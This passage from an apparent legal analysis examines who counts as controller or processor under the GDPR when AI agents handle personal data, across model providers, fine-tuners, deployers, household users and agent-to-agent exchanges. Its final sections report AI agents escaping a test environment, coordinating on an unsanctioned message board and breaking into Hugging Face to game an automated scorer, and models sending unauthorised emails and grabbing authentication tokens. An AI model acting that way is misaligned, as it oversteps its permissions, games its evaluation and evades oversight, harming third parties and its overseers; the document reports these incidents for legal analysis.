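ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* (2026), a record of OpenAI's published commitments from July 2026, states that only specialised contractors and certain authorised employees can see the business data stored on OpenAI's systems. The employees must need access for engineering support, "investigating potential platform abuse, and legal compliance". Engineering support fits the role of processor well, but legal compliance may not, because a company that looks through data to meet its own legal duties is acting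 for itself.

OpenAI's role also varies between its products. OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA*, the contract for its advertising tools, describes OpenAI as a processor "solely with respect to Restricted Processing", which is only part of what the tools do. Individuals can also be party to such contracts. Since July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* (2026) has applied to individual subscribers whose published websites collect personal data.

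In 2025, Anthropic's terms for businesses similarly made it a processor and barred it from training models on business customers' content. But the processor label may not fit every operation, as the two companies' retention rules at the time show. By default, OpenAI kept what customers sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days, partly to detect abuse. Anthropic could keep for up to two years any material that its software had flagged as a breach of its usage policy. If a classifier mistook a prompt about the Lisbon trip for stalking and the prompt stayed on file for two years, the provider would be keeping it to enforce its own policy, not to help with the trip.

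A promise not to train on customers' data is therefore important evidence, since it removes the most obvious purpose a provider could have of its own. It does not cover other uses of the logs. An authority would want to know which employees opened the logs and why, what the provider kept after customers left, and whether it used prompts to build classifiers that it then applied to everyone.

### Whether training sets purposes for later processing

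Even a provider that immediately deletes every prompt has shaped how the model responds. OpenAI has published a Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. Both documents describe the behaviour the company wants and rank the parties that give the model instructions. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude generally trusts Anthropic most, then "operators", then users, although the order is not strict. "Developer" and "operator" mean whoever builds on the model or sets it up, so they can cover both the agent vendor and the deployer.

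There is a serious case that a provider helps to set the purposes of later processing when it trains a model in this way. Training affects every product built on the model, while a vendor's system prompt affects only one, and customers who rent the model can't undo the training. If an employer's instruction conflicts with one of the provider's highest rules, the provider intends the model to follow the provider's rule. Processors do not normally put their own rules above their customers' instructions.

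Training influences an agent's behaviour most when its instructions don't cover the situation. Nobody had told the agent what to do about colleagues who might be in Lisbon, so it did what its training had made likely. If the provider had consistently rewarded the model for asking before it contacted other people, the agent would probably not have sent the colleague the flight times. The provider's lack of access to the calendar does not rule out its being a controller, since IAB Europe had no access to consent records and was still a controller for them.

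The main counterargument is that a general disposition is not a reason for a particular operation. A disposition to save the user money gives an agent no reason to open anyone's calendar until somebody has a trip to arrange. The agent opened the colleague's calendar because a shared taxi would make a particular trip cheaper, and that trip was the employer's. Similarly, a secretarial college that teaches its students to show initiative influences how they handle files throughout their careers, but it has no purpose for the files. The comparison is imperfect, because a college does not rank its own rules above those of a student's future employer or sit in the office while she works. Still, the EDPB asks why the processing took place, and "because the provider trained a helpful model" explains how the agent came to act but does not identify anyone's aim in processing the data.

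The behaviour documents mostly support this side. In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue goals beyond those that follow from their instructions, and gives raising OpenAI's revenue as an example of a forbidden goal. Anthropic wants Claude to take account of legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight. To the extent that training succeeds, the reasons for a model's actions should come from the operator and the user.

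In its opinion, the EDPB tells authorities to consider how the planned deployment informs the purpose of *development*. A provider that intends to sell a model for use in agents should say so when it explains why it collected the training data. That does not mean the purpose of development extends to everything customers do with the model.

Some trained behaviour serves the provider's own aims. One way to find it is to try to state the reason for an operation without mentioning anything the provider wants. This is possible for the message to the colleague. Now suppose that a provider trained its model to report suspected fraud to the police, and the employer's agent sent them an employee's expense claims. The employer did not want the disclosure and may not have known that it could happen. The provider wanted such disclosures, so it is probably a controller for this one. The provider need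 not profit from the disclosure, since the Jehovah's Witnesses community was not pursuing profit either. Anthropic's exception for harm to the company could raise the same issue if an agent looked up who a user was to decide whether helping him would embarrass Anthropic.

The documents are also only evidence. A provider could publish a rule against promoting its own products and still, perhaps unintentionally, train a model that steers travellers to the provider's booking partner. An authority would have to look at what the model did and what the provider knew about it. The case that the provider had its own purpose would be stronger if the provider noticed the steering, earned commission from it and left it in place.

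Training gives the provider influence over nearly every step an agent takes, but under current law the provider seldom has a purpose of its own for that step. It will therefore often have no controller's duties when the agent takes too much initiative, which is awkward because the provider has the most say over how much initiative the agent takes.

### Training on a customer's order

A fine-tuner works closer to the eventual use, so its role varies more. Suppose the employer sends a specialist firm 10,000 old travel requests and pays it to adapt a model to the company's habits. In the ICO's analysis, if the employer has meaningful influence over the main decisions in the fine-tuning, the employer is the controller and the firm is a processor. If the employer does not, the two are joint controllers, because their purposes and means are "inextricably linked in terms of the outcome".

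The second half of that analysis has the same weakness as the ICO's position on hosted models, since a firm that makes most of the technical decisions may still have no use for the data beyond earning its fee. A better sign of a separate purpose is what happens to the finished model. OpenAI promises that a customer's fine-tuned models are for that customer alone, and that it will not serve them to other customers or use them to train other models. A specialist looks like a processor if it makes and keeps the same promise, but not if it keeps the adapted model as the basis for its next product.

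In another ICO example, which may matter more for this kind of work, a consultancy analyses the tone of the queries that people type into a company's application. The ICO thinks the consultancy could be a joint controller if the company's instructions are high-level and the consultancy uses a lot of its own judgement as a result. "Make the model good at travel" is also a high-level instruction. A fine-tuner that receives only this has to decide which requests to include, whether to leave in the medical ones and how long to keep copies, and these are decisions about essential means. It would then be in a similar position to the accounting firm that decides for itself which of its client's data to audit.

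The content of the training also matters. A firm might train the model to look for colleagues at the destination whenever it plans a trip. This is much more specific than a general tendency to be helpful, and is close to a standing instruction to search other people's calendars. If the employer ordered that behaviour, the employer has expressed its own purpose through the training data. If the firm added it to make the product seem clever, the firm has more influence over the search than the original provider had, but it still lacks a purpose of its own unless it gains something from the search beyond a satisfied customer.

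### Training to sell a specialised model

A company may also fine-tune a model on its own initiative, for example by training it on travel bookings and then selling it to employers. According to the CNIL, a provider that retrains a model on a dataset it set up itself is a controller if it pursues its own purpose and determines the essential means. The company in this example does both, so it needs its own legal basis for using the bookings.

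A developer's status after it sells a model depends on who runs the model. If the developer hosts it for customers, it is in the same position as any other provider. If it delivers a copy that the customer runs on its own machines, it has no part in the customer's processing. Delivering the copy may itself involve personal data, however. The ICO says that a developer that sells an "off-the-shelf" copy "could be a controller" and has to examine the risk that someone could identify people from the model. The EDPB's opinion gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to mimic it. Such a model cannot be anonymous, so anyone who sells a copy is disclosing personal data.

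A specialised model can also carry data from two rounds of training. If the original model had memorised personal data, the fine-tuner has acquired those data along with it and should check how the first developer obtained them. (The AI Act has its own test for when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties, and it does not decide who is a controller.)

### Releasing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download and run the model. The ICO thinks that third parties who adopt and modify such models on their own computers are likely to be separate controllers, because they set their own purposes without any agreement with the developer. Similarly, the CNIL considers whoever puts a dataset containing personal data online to be responsible in principle for publishing it but not for what others do with it, although the publisher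 may set conditions for reuse.

Releasing a model can itself be a processing operation. In 2025 the CNIL repeated the EDPB's view that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise it. If the weights contain such data, the ICO treats publishing them as a disclosure that must be fair, lawful and transparent. It also warns that a release is irreversible and that others may remove the model's safeguards. The EDPB observed in its scraping guidelines that even the developer cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. After an open release, the developer cannot change the copies others have downloaded. The ICO therefore suggests that developers who cannot remove the data should restrict access to the model instead of publishing it.

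Suppose the employer instead downloads an open model and runs the whole travel agent on its own servers. The model has the same training as the hosted version, so it would be just as likely to message the colleague. The model's developer receives no prompts, earns no fee and will probably never learn of the trip.

Downloadable models are perhaps the strongest argument against treating training as what sets the purposes of later processing. If it did, the developer would be a controller for every run of every copy, including runs by people who had retrained the model to behave differently. Yet the developer could not tell the client's staff that an agent had their names, or give them access to the data. The Jehovah's Witnesses community was a controller even without access to its preachers' notes, but it organised their work and benefited from it, whereas the developer of a downloaded model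 neither organises the later processing nor gets anything from it.

A developer is plainly the controller for training its model, and the ICO expects it to consider the risks of later uses when it weighs its legitimate interests in that training. Because releasing the model is a deliberate decision, someone might object that a developer should not be able to avoid responsibility by giving up control. The legitimate-interests assessment for training is the right place to address that objection.

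### When each status applies

The table applies the EU test to each party. Each entry covers a particular operation, so one company can appear in several entries. The entries on running a model and enforcing a usage policy are less settled than those on training.

| Party and activity | Controller | Joint controller | Processor | Outside the processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider, training | Selects personal data for its own model | Decides with another company to develop a model, and they set the collection criteria together | Trains only on a customer's order and instructions | Another company did the training |
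| Model provider, running the model | Trained the model to carry out an operation that serves only the provider's own aim | Shares a purpose with the customer and helps to decide essential means | Runs the model for a fee and gives the customer enough information to check compliance | The customer runs its own copy |
| Model provider, using the logs | Trains its next model on prompts, or screens them to enforce its own policy | The customer supplies prompts for training in return for a benefit (joint for the transfer only) | Uses the logs only to deliver and secure the customer's service | Never receives the prompts |
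| Fine-tuner | Builds its own dataset to make a model it can sell | Decides essential means with the customer and wants the result for itself too | Follows the customer's instructions and keeps neither the data nor the model | Has delivered a copy that the customer runs alone |
| Open-weight developer | Trains on personal data, or publishes weights from which people can extract them | Develops or releases the model together with another company | Also hosts the model for a customer, for a fee | Others run the downloaded model for their own purposes |

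## Deployers, agent vendors, tool services and users

A model provider seldom has its own reason for a particular step the agent takes, so the parties closer to the task are more likely to be controllers. For the Lisbon trip, these are the employer (which regulators consider first), the vendor that runs the agent, the services the agent calls and the employee who asked for the booking.

### The organisation that puts the agent to work

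According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, an organisation stays responsible for what its agent does with personal data. Developers and deployers may lose full control over how an agent behaves, but they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. Many agents also have controls that let an organisation, for example, set a spending limit above which the agent needs approval, or restrict it to certain internal files for a given task.

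This is a good argument for treating the employer as a controller, because the employer switched the agent on for its own business, much as the clothing shop embedded the Like button. But the argument doesn't show whether the vendor is a controller too. The ICO lists the division of roles along the supply chain as one of the novel risks of agents but does not say how to divide those roles.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, has taken a similar position in draft guidelines on its data-protection treaty, Convention 108+. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the August draft, under which calling a system an agent should not "displace nor dilute or alter" the roles of controllers and processors. The draft also attributes agentic behaviour to how someone configures a system at deployment, not to a property of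 the model. That points to whoever configured it, which could be the employer or the vendor. The committee had scheduled adoption for its November 2026 plenary, so the final wording may differ. The guidelines are meant to interpret the treaty without adding obligations.

In June 2026, the EDPB and the European Commission were still preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, expected a first draft soon and thought the two bodies could adopt a final version by the end of the year. An EDPB legal officer told a conference in Dublin that the guidelines would cover topics including transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. She did not mention the roles of an agent's suppliers, so the guidelines may not settle those roles.

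The law firm Bristows describes a different default, in which authorities and courts tend to pick the party best placed to protect individuals. That will often be the developer, because it can change the product for everyone. But being able to fix a product is not part of the CJEU's test. Bristows also suggests joint control among developers, deployers and intermediaries as a possible solution, and jokes that this avoids having to answer the question. The question remains, because joint controllers each need a purpose of their own.

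### Sorting outside services

The AEPD has worked out the roles in most detail. If an organisation runs an agent entirely on its own machines, the Spanish authority sees no further question about who is responsible. Most agents call outside services, though, and the AEPD sorts these largely by the data that passes between them and the agent:

| What the agent does | Role of the other company |
|---|---|
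| Fetches non-personal information, such as opening hours, without revealing who the user is | None |
| Sends non-personal material for storage, translation or reasoning, and the service doesn't link it to a user | None |
| Sends the same material, and the service links it to a user in order to remember the context | Processor |
| Sends personal data for the same kind of work | Processor |
| Obtains personal data from someone else's records, such as a car-rental firm's bills for an employee | Separate controller |
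| Transmits personal data to another organisation, such as a patient's treatment costs to an insurer | Depends on the relationship; the insurer is a separate controller |
| Runs as a service that another company supplies | Processor |

This is a useful first sort, but the data alone can't determine a company's role. A translation service and an airline might both receive the employee's passport details, but the translation service would use them only to do a job for the employer, while the airline would use them to run its own flights. The AEPD recognises this in its insurer example, where it tells controllers to analyse such a relationship as if no agent were involved. An employer that uses the table should also ask what each service needs the data for.

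The rows with no role are easy to get wrong. A request for Thursday's weather in Lisbon contains no personal data, but if the agent sends it from the employee's logged-in account, the weather service can connect the trip to her. The AEPD sets the same condition. According to Rijo, the Council of Europe's draft also warns that personal data may be processed in intermediate steps even when the first input and the final output contain none.

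The AEPD expects the controller to document the data flows and identify the role of every third party. This is manageable if people choose the services. But if the agent finds a translation website during a run and pastes in the calendar entry, the employer may have a new processor without the contract that Article 28 requires. Among other measures, the AEPD suggests a catalogue of approved services, which would prevent this.

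An outside service may also try to deal with the employee directly, for example by asking her to accept cookies or new terms. The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf just to reach a news page, and it opposes letting agents consent automatically without some control. Under the GDPR, consent must be a free and informed indication of what the person wants. An agent clicking "accept" to reach a timetable is poor evidence of what the employee wanted, so the website may have no valid basis for the data it then collects.

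The last row of the table is based on a comparison with a travel agency that an employer hires to arrange staff trips. The AEPD calls such an agency a processor and expects the same guarantees from it whether people or software do the work. The EDPB, however, treats the travel agency in its package-holiday example as a controller. These positions are consistent because the EDPB's agency sells holidays to its own customers, whereas the AEPD's carries out an employer's procedures. An agent vendor is therefore a processor only as long as it acts like the hired agency. If it treats the employees as its own customers, for instance by offering them weekend breaks, it becomes a controller for that activity.

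### How a mere means can bring new purposes

The AEPD considers that using an agent is not a purpose in itself, so an employer that replaces a travel assistant with an agent using the same data and services does not need a new legal basis. Yet the AEPD also warns that agents can add purposes to the processing, which seems odd if they are only tools.

The two statements are consistent if people set the new purposes. A shop may install a security camera to guard against theft, but the manager can also use it to time the staff's breaks. Agents create similar opportunities. The AEPD mentions outside services that use the data to retrain models, and logs that become "hyper-surveillance" of the employees who use the agent. In both cases, a company has decided to use the data for another purpose and can be identified with the controller test.

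This reading doesn't cover an aim that appears only in the agent's own plan. The AEPD treats unpredictable behaviour mostly as a failure of control, and attributes it to particular implementations rather than to the nature of agents. When it discusses access logs, it traces the agent's access to data to the system's design, its configuration and users' prompts. It adds that the controller contributed to the design, at least by choosing that system.

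On this account, there is always a human decision somewhere behind an access. That helps an investigator explain what caused the access, and the vendor, the employer and the employee may all have contributed to it. But it doesn't show whose purpose the access served.

### When product design fixes essential means

Every agent product comes with some decisions already made. Under the EDPB's approach to ready-made services, these decisions do not make the vendor a controller as long as the customer knowingly approves them. Once the customer's approval is only nominal, the design therefore becomes the vendor's own decision on essential means.

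**Default goals.** Suppose the vendor's agent checks every employee's calendar each morning for trips that it could offer to book. If the vendor explains this before the sale and the employer can turn it off, the employer has decided to monitor calendars. If the vendor instead adds the feature in an overnight update and announces it as "smarter travel suggestions", the employer has not approved the monitoring. The vendor has chosen the type of data and the people affected, who include everyone named in any calendar entry.

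If the vendor earns a commission on the extra bookings, it has a purpose of its own and is probably a controller for the morning check. If it only wanted to improve the product, its status is much less clear, because Article 28(10) refers to a processor that determines purposes *and* means. But even as a processor, it would have breached its duties, because no documented instruction covered the check.

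A vendor may sell a fixed set of tools on non-negotiable terms and still be a processor. How much the customer can learn about the tools matters more than whether it can negotiate the terms. For example, an employer that accepts an agent which "may contact third-party services as needed" has not approved any category of recipient.

An employer can check whether it has decided the essential means of processing by trying to fill in its record of processing activities from the vendor's documentation. Article 30 generally requires this record, and the AEPD wants organisations to update it when an agent takes over work that people used to do. The record has to state the categories of data, the people they concern, the recipients and, where possible, the storage periods, which is almost exactly the EDPB's list of essential means. If the employer has to leave an item blank, it hasn't made that decision,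 and either the vendor has or the agent will during the run.

The AEPD describes two extremes for organising an agent's memory. One is a single store for everything, from which the agent selects what to use each time. The other divides the memory by activity, case and user. A vendor that offers only the single store makes it possible for notes from a performance review to turn up in a travel booking, and makes it difficult for the employer to set different storage periods for the two kinds of data.

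Even so, the law places the main duty on the employer. Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to ensure that, by default, they process only the data necessary for each purpose. The employer must therefore change unsuitable default settings, or buy a different product if it can't. Producers could redesign the product, but they have no such duty unless they are controllers themselves. Recital 78, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble, says only that they "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. A bank can probably negotiate a separate memory for each department, but a dental practice with two receptionists can't.

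The degree of autonomy raises the same problem. The AEPD calls it a design decision of the controller, ranging from an agent that proposes actions a person then carries out to one that acts while a person watches. If the vendor's product supports only the second kind, the controller can decide only whether to buy it.

### Agents that employees build

Some agents have no outside vendor in the usual sense because an employee built them. The AEPD calls this "Build Your Own Agentic", after "bring your own device". Its example is n8n, a program in which users can connect services to one another on a screen. An agent that seems to work after an hour's effort can hide complexity, including where the data goes and how long it stays there. The ICO adds that staff may create agents for a single task and remove them soon afterwards. The data protection officer, who monitors an organisation's compliance,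 might never hear of them.

Suppose a sales assistant, without approval, connects her company's customer database to her personal account with an AI service so that an agent can draft follow-up emails. Under the EDPB's presumption, the company is still the controller for the drafting, because writing to its customers is its own business. She chose a new recipient for the data, which is an essential means, but she had no separate purpose. She would have one if she used the same agent to find clients for a firm of her own.

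A ban on home-made agents would help the company less than it might expect. Articles 29 and 32 require people working under a controller's authority to process data only on its instructions, and the controller must take steps to ensure this. A ban in the staff handbook is a weak step if any employee can export the whole database. A company that encourages its staff to experiment is in a worse position, because it resembles the Jehovah's Witnesses community, which organised its preachers' work and knew in general terms that they took notes.

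The AI service's role depends on the terms of the assistant's personal account. If it only answers her prompts, it is doing a processor's job without a processor's contract. If the terms let it train on what she sends, it is a controller for the training, and the company's customers are in a dataset that the company doesn't know about and couldn't tell them about if they asked. Partly for this reason, the AEPD wants functional, IT and quality managers, and the data protection officer where appropriate, to take part before an organisation brings an agent into any of its processes.

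### The household exemption

Individuals can now get an AI agent without going through an employer. OpenAI, for example, launched ChatGPT agent for paying subscribers in July 2025. The ICO expects most people to get such personal assistants from an outside supplier rather than build their own. To be useful, an assistant might need access to the user's messages, calendar and accounts, and possibly their ID.

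If a user in the EU asks such an agent to arrange her sister's birthday dinner, it might read messages from a dozen friends to find a free evening, note who is vegetarian and book a table. She sets the purpose and chooses which accounts to connect, so under the ordinary test she would be a controller of her friends' data. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity, may exempt her from a controller's duties. The AEPD left domestic use out of its guidance but noted that legal duties may arise there too.

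The CJEU interpreted the same exemption in the 1995 directive narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), a church volunteer in Sweden made web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues. The exemption did not cover her because publishing on the internet made the data accessible to an indefinite number of people.

In *Ryneš* (C-212/13, 2014), a Czech man whose windows had been broken put a camera under the eaves of his house. It also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The CJEU held that this was not a "purely" personal activity because the camera pointed outwards from his private setting and covered a public space. But it accepted that writing letters and keeping an address book are personal activities even when they incidentally concern other people's private lives. Recital 18 of the GDPR similarly lists correspondence, address books and social networking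 as possible personal activities.

The birthday dinner is therefore almost certainly exempt. If the agent puts the guest list on a public web page, the publication is not exempt under *Lindqvist*. If the user connects the agent to a doorbell camera that films the street, the filming is not exempt under *Ryneš*. The exemption also does not cover a self-employed decorator who lets the agent handle his clients' messages. He is a controller like any other business, and he needs a processor's contract with any supplier that handles the messages for him.

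Research about other people is harder to classify. A user might ask the agent to find out everything it can about a new neighbour. Neither judgment settles whether the exemption covers this, because nothing is published and no camera points at the street. Few people would think that the GDPR applies to someone who types a neighbour's name into a search engine out of curiosity. An agent can compile a thorough dossier in a few minutes, which is much more intrusive, but the exemption depends on whether the activity is purely personal, not on how much it reveals.

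### What falls on the supplier

The household exemption does not cover the company that supplies the agent. Under Recital 18, the GDPR applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means" for household processing. The recital does not specify which of the two the supplier is, and either classification creates problems.

If the supplier is only a processor, the user is the only controller, and she is exempt, so nobody has a controller's duties towards the friends. The supplier has to keep the friends' messages secure, but no one needs a legal basis for reading them, and no one has to tell the friends about the agent or answer them if they ask what it holds.

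If the supplier is a controller for everything the agent reads, it has all those duties for the contents of every connected inbox. Inboxes often contain details of illnesses, religious festivals and political arguments, which the Article 9 prohibition covers, and the user's friends have not consented to the processing. The CJEU faced a similar difficulty with search engines in *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019). It applied the prohibition to them only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, and in practice only after someone asks for a link to be removed. In *Russmedia*, by contrast, it required a website to check for sensitive data in advance. Applying that approach to inboxes could make it very hard to offer a personal agent lawfully.

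The supplier is arguably a processor, because the user chose the task and pays a fee, and the supplier has no interest in the task's details. The main objection is that the EDPB's model depends on a customer who reads a detailed description and decides whether to approve it, which a private subscriber is unlikely to do for an agent with access to her whole digital life. The ICO doubts that members of the public could apply or update governance rules for an agent without help. It considers suppliers responsible for good governance before the sale and for making sure the product suits its customers and their tasks. But it does not say that this makes them controllers, and a customer's lack of expertise does not give the supplier a purpose of its own.

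The supplier's role is more accurately assessed for each operation. Reading the friends' messages to find a free evening serves the user's purpose, so the supplier looks like a processor for that operation if it earns only the subscription fee. It is a controller if it keeps a profile of the user's tastes to sell her other products, favours restaurants that pay it, or trains a model on her messages. The ICO notes that personal assistants may combine information from many separate services, including information about people the user deals with. A large, permanent store of such information is harder to explain as part of one task. Suppliers of consumer services often accept that they are controllers. OpenAI's European privacy policy, for example, has named an OpenAI company as the controller for personal ChatGPT accounts.

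Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has concentrated on training. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, concerns several unnamed global technology companies that the DPC supervises for the whole EU. Some had planned to train their models on data that an agent or similar tool had extracted from private messages. The DPC told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and secured commitments that it would not happen. It was also concerned that people who write to someone with an agent probably do not know that the agent may read their messages.

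The statement does not discuss who is a controller. But the authority could hold the companies to account for the training only because they would have done it for their own purposes, which fits the division by operation. The commitments keep the friends' messages out of a training set but do not stop the agent from reading them. The Data Protection Commission said it would continue assessing other issues with agents.

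A supplier that is a controller for some use of the messages would normally have to inform the user's friends under Article 14. It has their addresses and could email them all, but telling everyone in a user's inbox that its software had read their messages would do little for their privacy. Article 14 makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort, though the controller must still protect their interests, for example by publishing the information. A notice on the supplier's website would give little protection to a friend who doesn't know that the user has an agent.

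The gap in GDPR duties is widest when no company runs the agent. On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority warned of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw, open-source software that people can run on their own computers. An agent with broad access to someone's apps can leak private data or let an attacker take over their accounts. A private user of OpenClaw is exempt from the GDPR for her household tasks, and the programmers who published the code do not process her friends' messages. If she also runs the language model herself, possibly nobody owes her friends any duty under the GDPR. If she rents the model, its provider is bound, but perhaps only as a processor. A business that installs the same software does not get the household exemption.

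### When one company's agent writes to another's

In the Lisbon example, the employer's agent messaged the hotel's booking agent about a late arrival. The AEPD's method works well here. If two clerks had exchanged the same message, the employer would have disclosed the employee's name and flight number for its own purpose, and the hotel would have collected them for its own. Each company is therefore a controller for its side of the exchange. If the second agent instead works for the employer, for example by checking its invoices, the company that supplies it is a processor.

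Agents can exchange more data than either company planned. Suppose the hotel's agent asks for the employee's date of birth and home address, and the employer's agent supplies both. The hotel determined why it wanted the data and has to justify collecting them. The employer is still responsible for the disclosure, which was part of arranging its trip, and must itself ensure that it discloses no more than necessary, even when the hotel asks for more. The Council of Europe's draft recommends separating an agent's permission to read data from its permission to transmit them, according to Rijo. The employer's agent could then look up the home address but not send it to a hotel.

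The ICO is concerned that people can't see much of this communication, and it warns that errors can spread from one agent to the next. If the employer's agent wrongly tells the hotel that the employee uses a wheelchair, the hotel's agent may pass this on to a taxi firm, and each company then has a false record about her health. Article 19 requires a controller that corrects or erases data to tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service (C-154/21), the CJEU held that individuals can generally ask for the actual identity of the recipients, not just the categories. The employer can't notify the recipients or identify them to her unless it keeps a record of every outside agent that received her data.

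The hotel's agent might also offer a cheaper room in return for the employee's travel history, which the hotel wants for marketing, and the employer's agent might accept. If a travel manager had agreed to this, the exchange would closely resemble the Like button arrangement, with data given in return for a commercial benefit, and the two companies would probably be joint controllers for the transfer. When the agents make the deal, the hotel's purpose is still clear enough, because it had presumably decided to collect guests' histories. But the employer had decided only to send someone to Lisbon at a reasonable price. Whether that amounts to a decision to trade the employee's history depends on how much an instruction to save money covers.

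## Subgoals that nobody specified

An agent told to save money has to work out how, and it might trade a traveller's history for a cheaper room. Trading the history is a subgoal, an intermediate aim that an agent adopts because it serves the goal it was given. This subgoal is unspecified because no party wrote it down, approved it or specifically foresaw it. Whether anyone "determined" such a subgoal in the GDPR's sense depends partly on how it came about.

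### Where unspecified subgoals come from

Ordinary planning produces many subgoals that nobody specified. In the Lisbon example, the agent reads in a calendar that a colleague will be in the same city. They could share a taxi, so the agent now has a reason to get the colleague's flight times. Nobody could have written that subgoal in advance without knowing what the calendar contained. The agent's overall goal stays the same. Nannini and colleagues place systems that change their own goals without outside control in "the domain of science fiction", but an agent can adopt subgoals nobody expected while pursuing exactly the goal it received.

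Training also gives a model habits. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a person or program scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the result, an intrusive shortcut can score as well as a careful solution, and the model may take similar shortcuts in tasks the trainers never considered. Reed and colleagues warn that this kind of training may reward strategies for getting around monitoring and guardrails. They add that an agent built elsewhere may tolerate more or less risk than the company that uses it, and that the company may struggle to notice or correct the difference.

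Some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems of many kinds would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea as "instrumental convergence", the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Both were thinking of much more capable machines than an AI travel agent. For data protection, the resources that matter are information and access. Knowing more about people helps with travel, recruitment and refunds, so an agent can end up collecting personal data whatever its task.

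*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a well-known and fairly harmless example from 2025, an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and at one point proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. Selling below cost was only a poor way to do its assigned job, but contacting security was a new aim that nobody had set.

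More direct evidence about access had appeared by early 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes an Anthropic risk report on its model Opus 4.6. In rare instances the model sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. In internal pilot use, Anthropic also observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", which are digital passes that let software into an account. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". In an office full of personal data, though, a model that behaves this way may disclose people's details in an unauthorised email or use a token to open their records.

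### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

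OpenAI had set the agents cybersecurity exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had initially reported instead that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents did give that reason, while others wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.

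Part of the plan rested on the agents' mistaken assumption that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the subgoal originated in a belief that no person at OpenAI held. Subgoals also spread between agents. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents in a random sample had received work derived from it.

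METR's account of the motive is useful but limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted the review to the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". They inferred motives largely from the agents' recorded reasoning, and Reed and colleagues caution that a model's explanation of its own decisions need not be true. A data-protection authority that wanted to know why an agent had opened a particular file would have the same difficulty and would probably have fewer experts.

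California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he challenges. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

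The state is relying on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. Its case is about what OpenAI did and should have expected, so it doesn't need to show that OpenAI had a purpose for breaking into Hugging Face. A controller under the GDPR must have determined a purpose, which is different from foreseeing harm.

The incident is also a weak test of how to divide responsibility between companies, because OpenAI was the only company in the deployment. It trained the models, ran the test environment, launched the agents and gave them their tasks, so it was the model provider, vendor, deployer and user at once. If the agents had processed personal data, an authority could still have disagreed with OpenAI about whether OpenAI was a controller.

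### Anthropic's incidents

The same month, Anthropic disclosed a group of incidents in tests it had run with an outside firm, Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later searched far more transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents Anthropic identified arose in evaluations Irregular had built, and that the instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access.

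This case is more about a faulty test than a subgoal nobody specified. The models were asked to attack something, and the people running the exercises had mistakenly left real targets within reach. Irregular's position is still a little like an agent vendor's, with Anthropic supplying the model.

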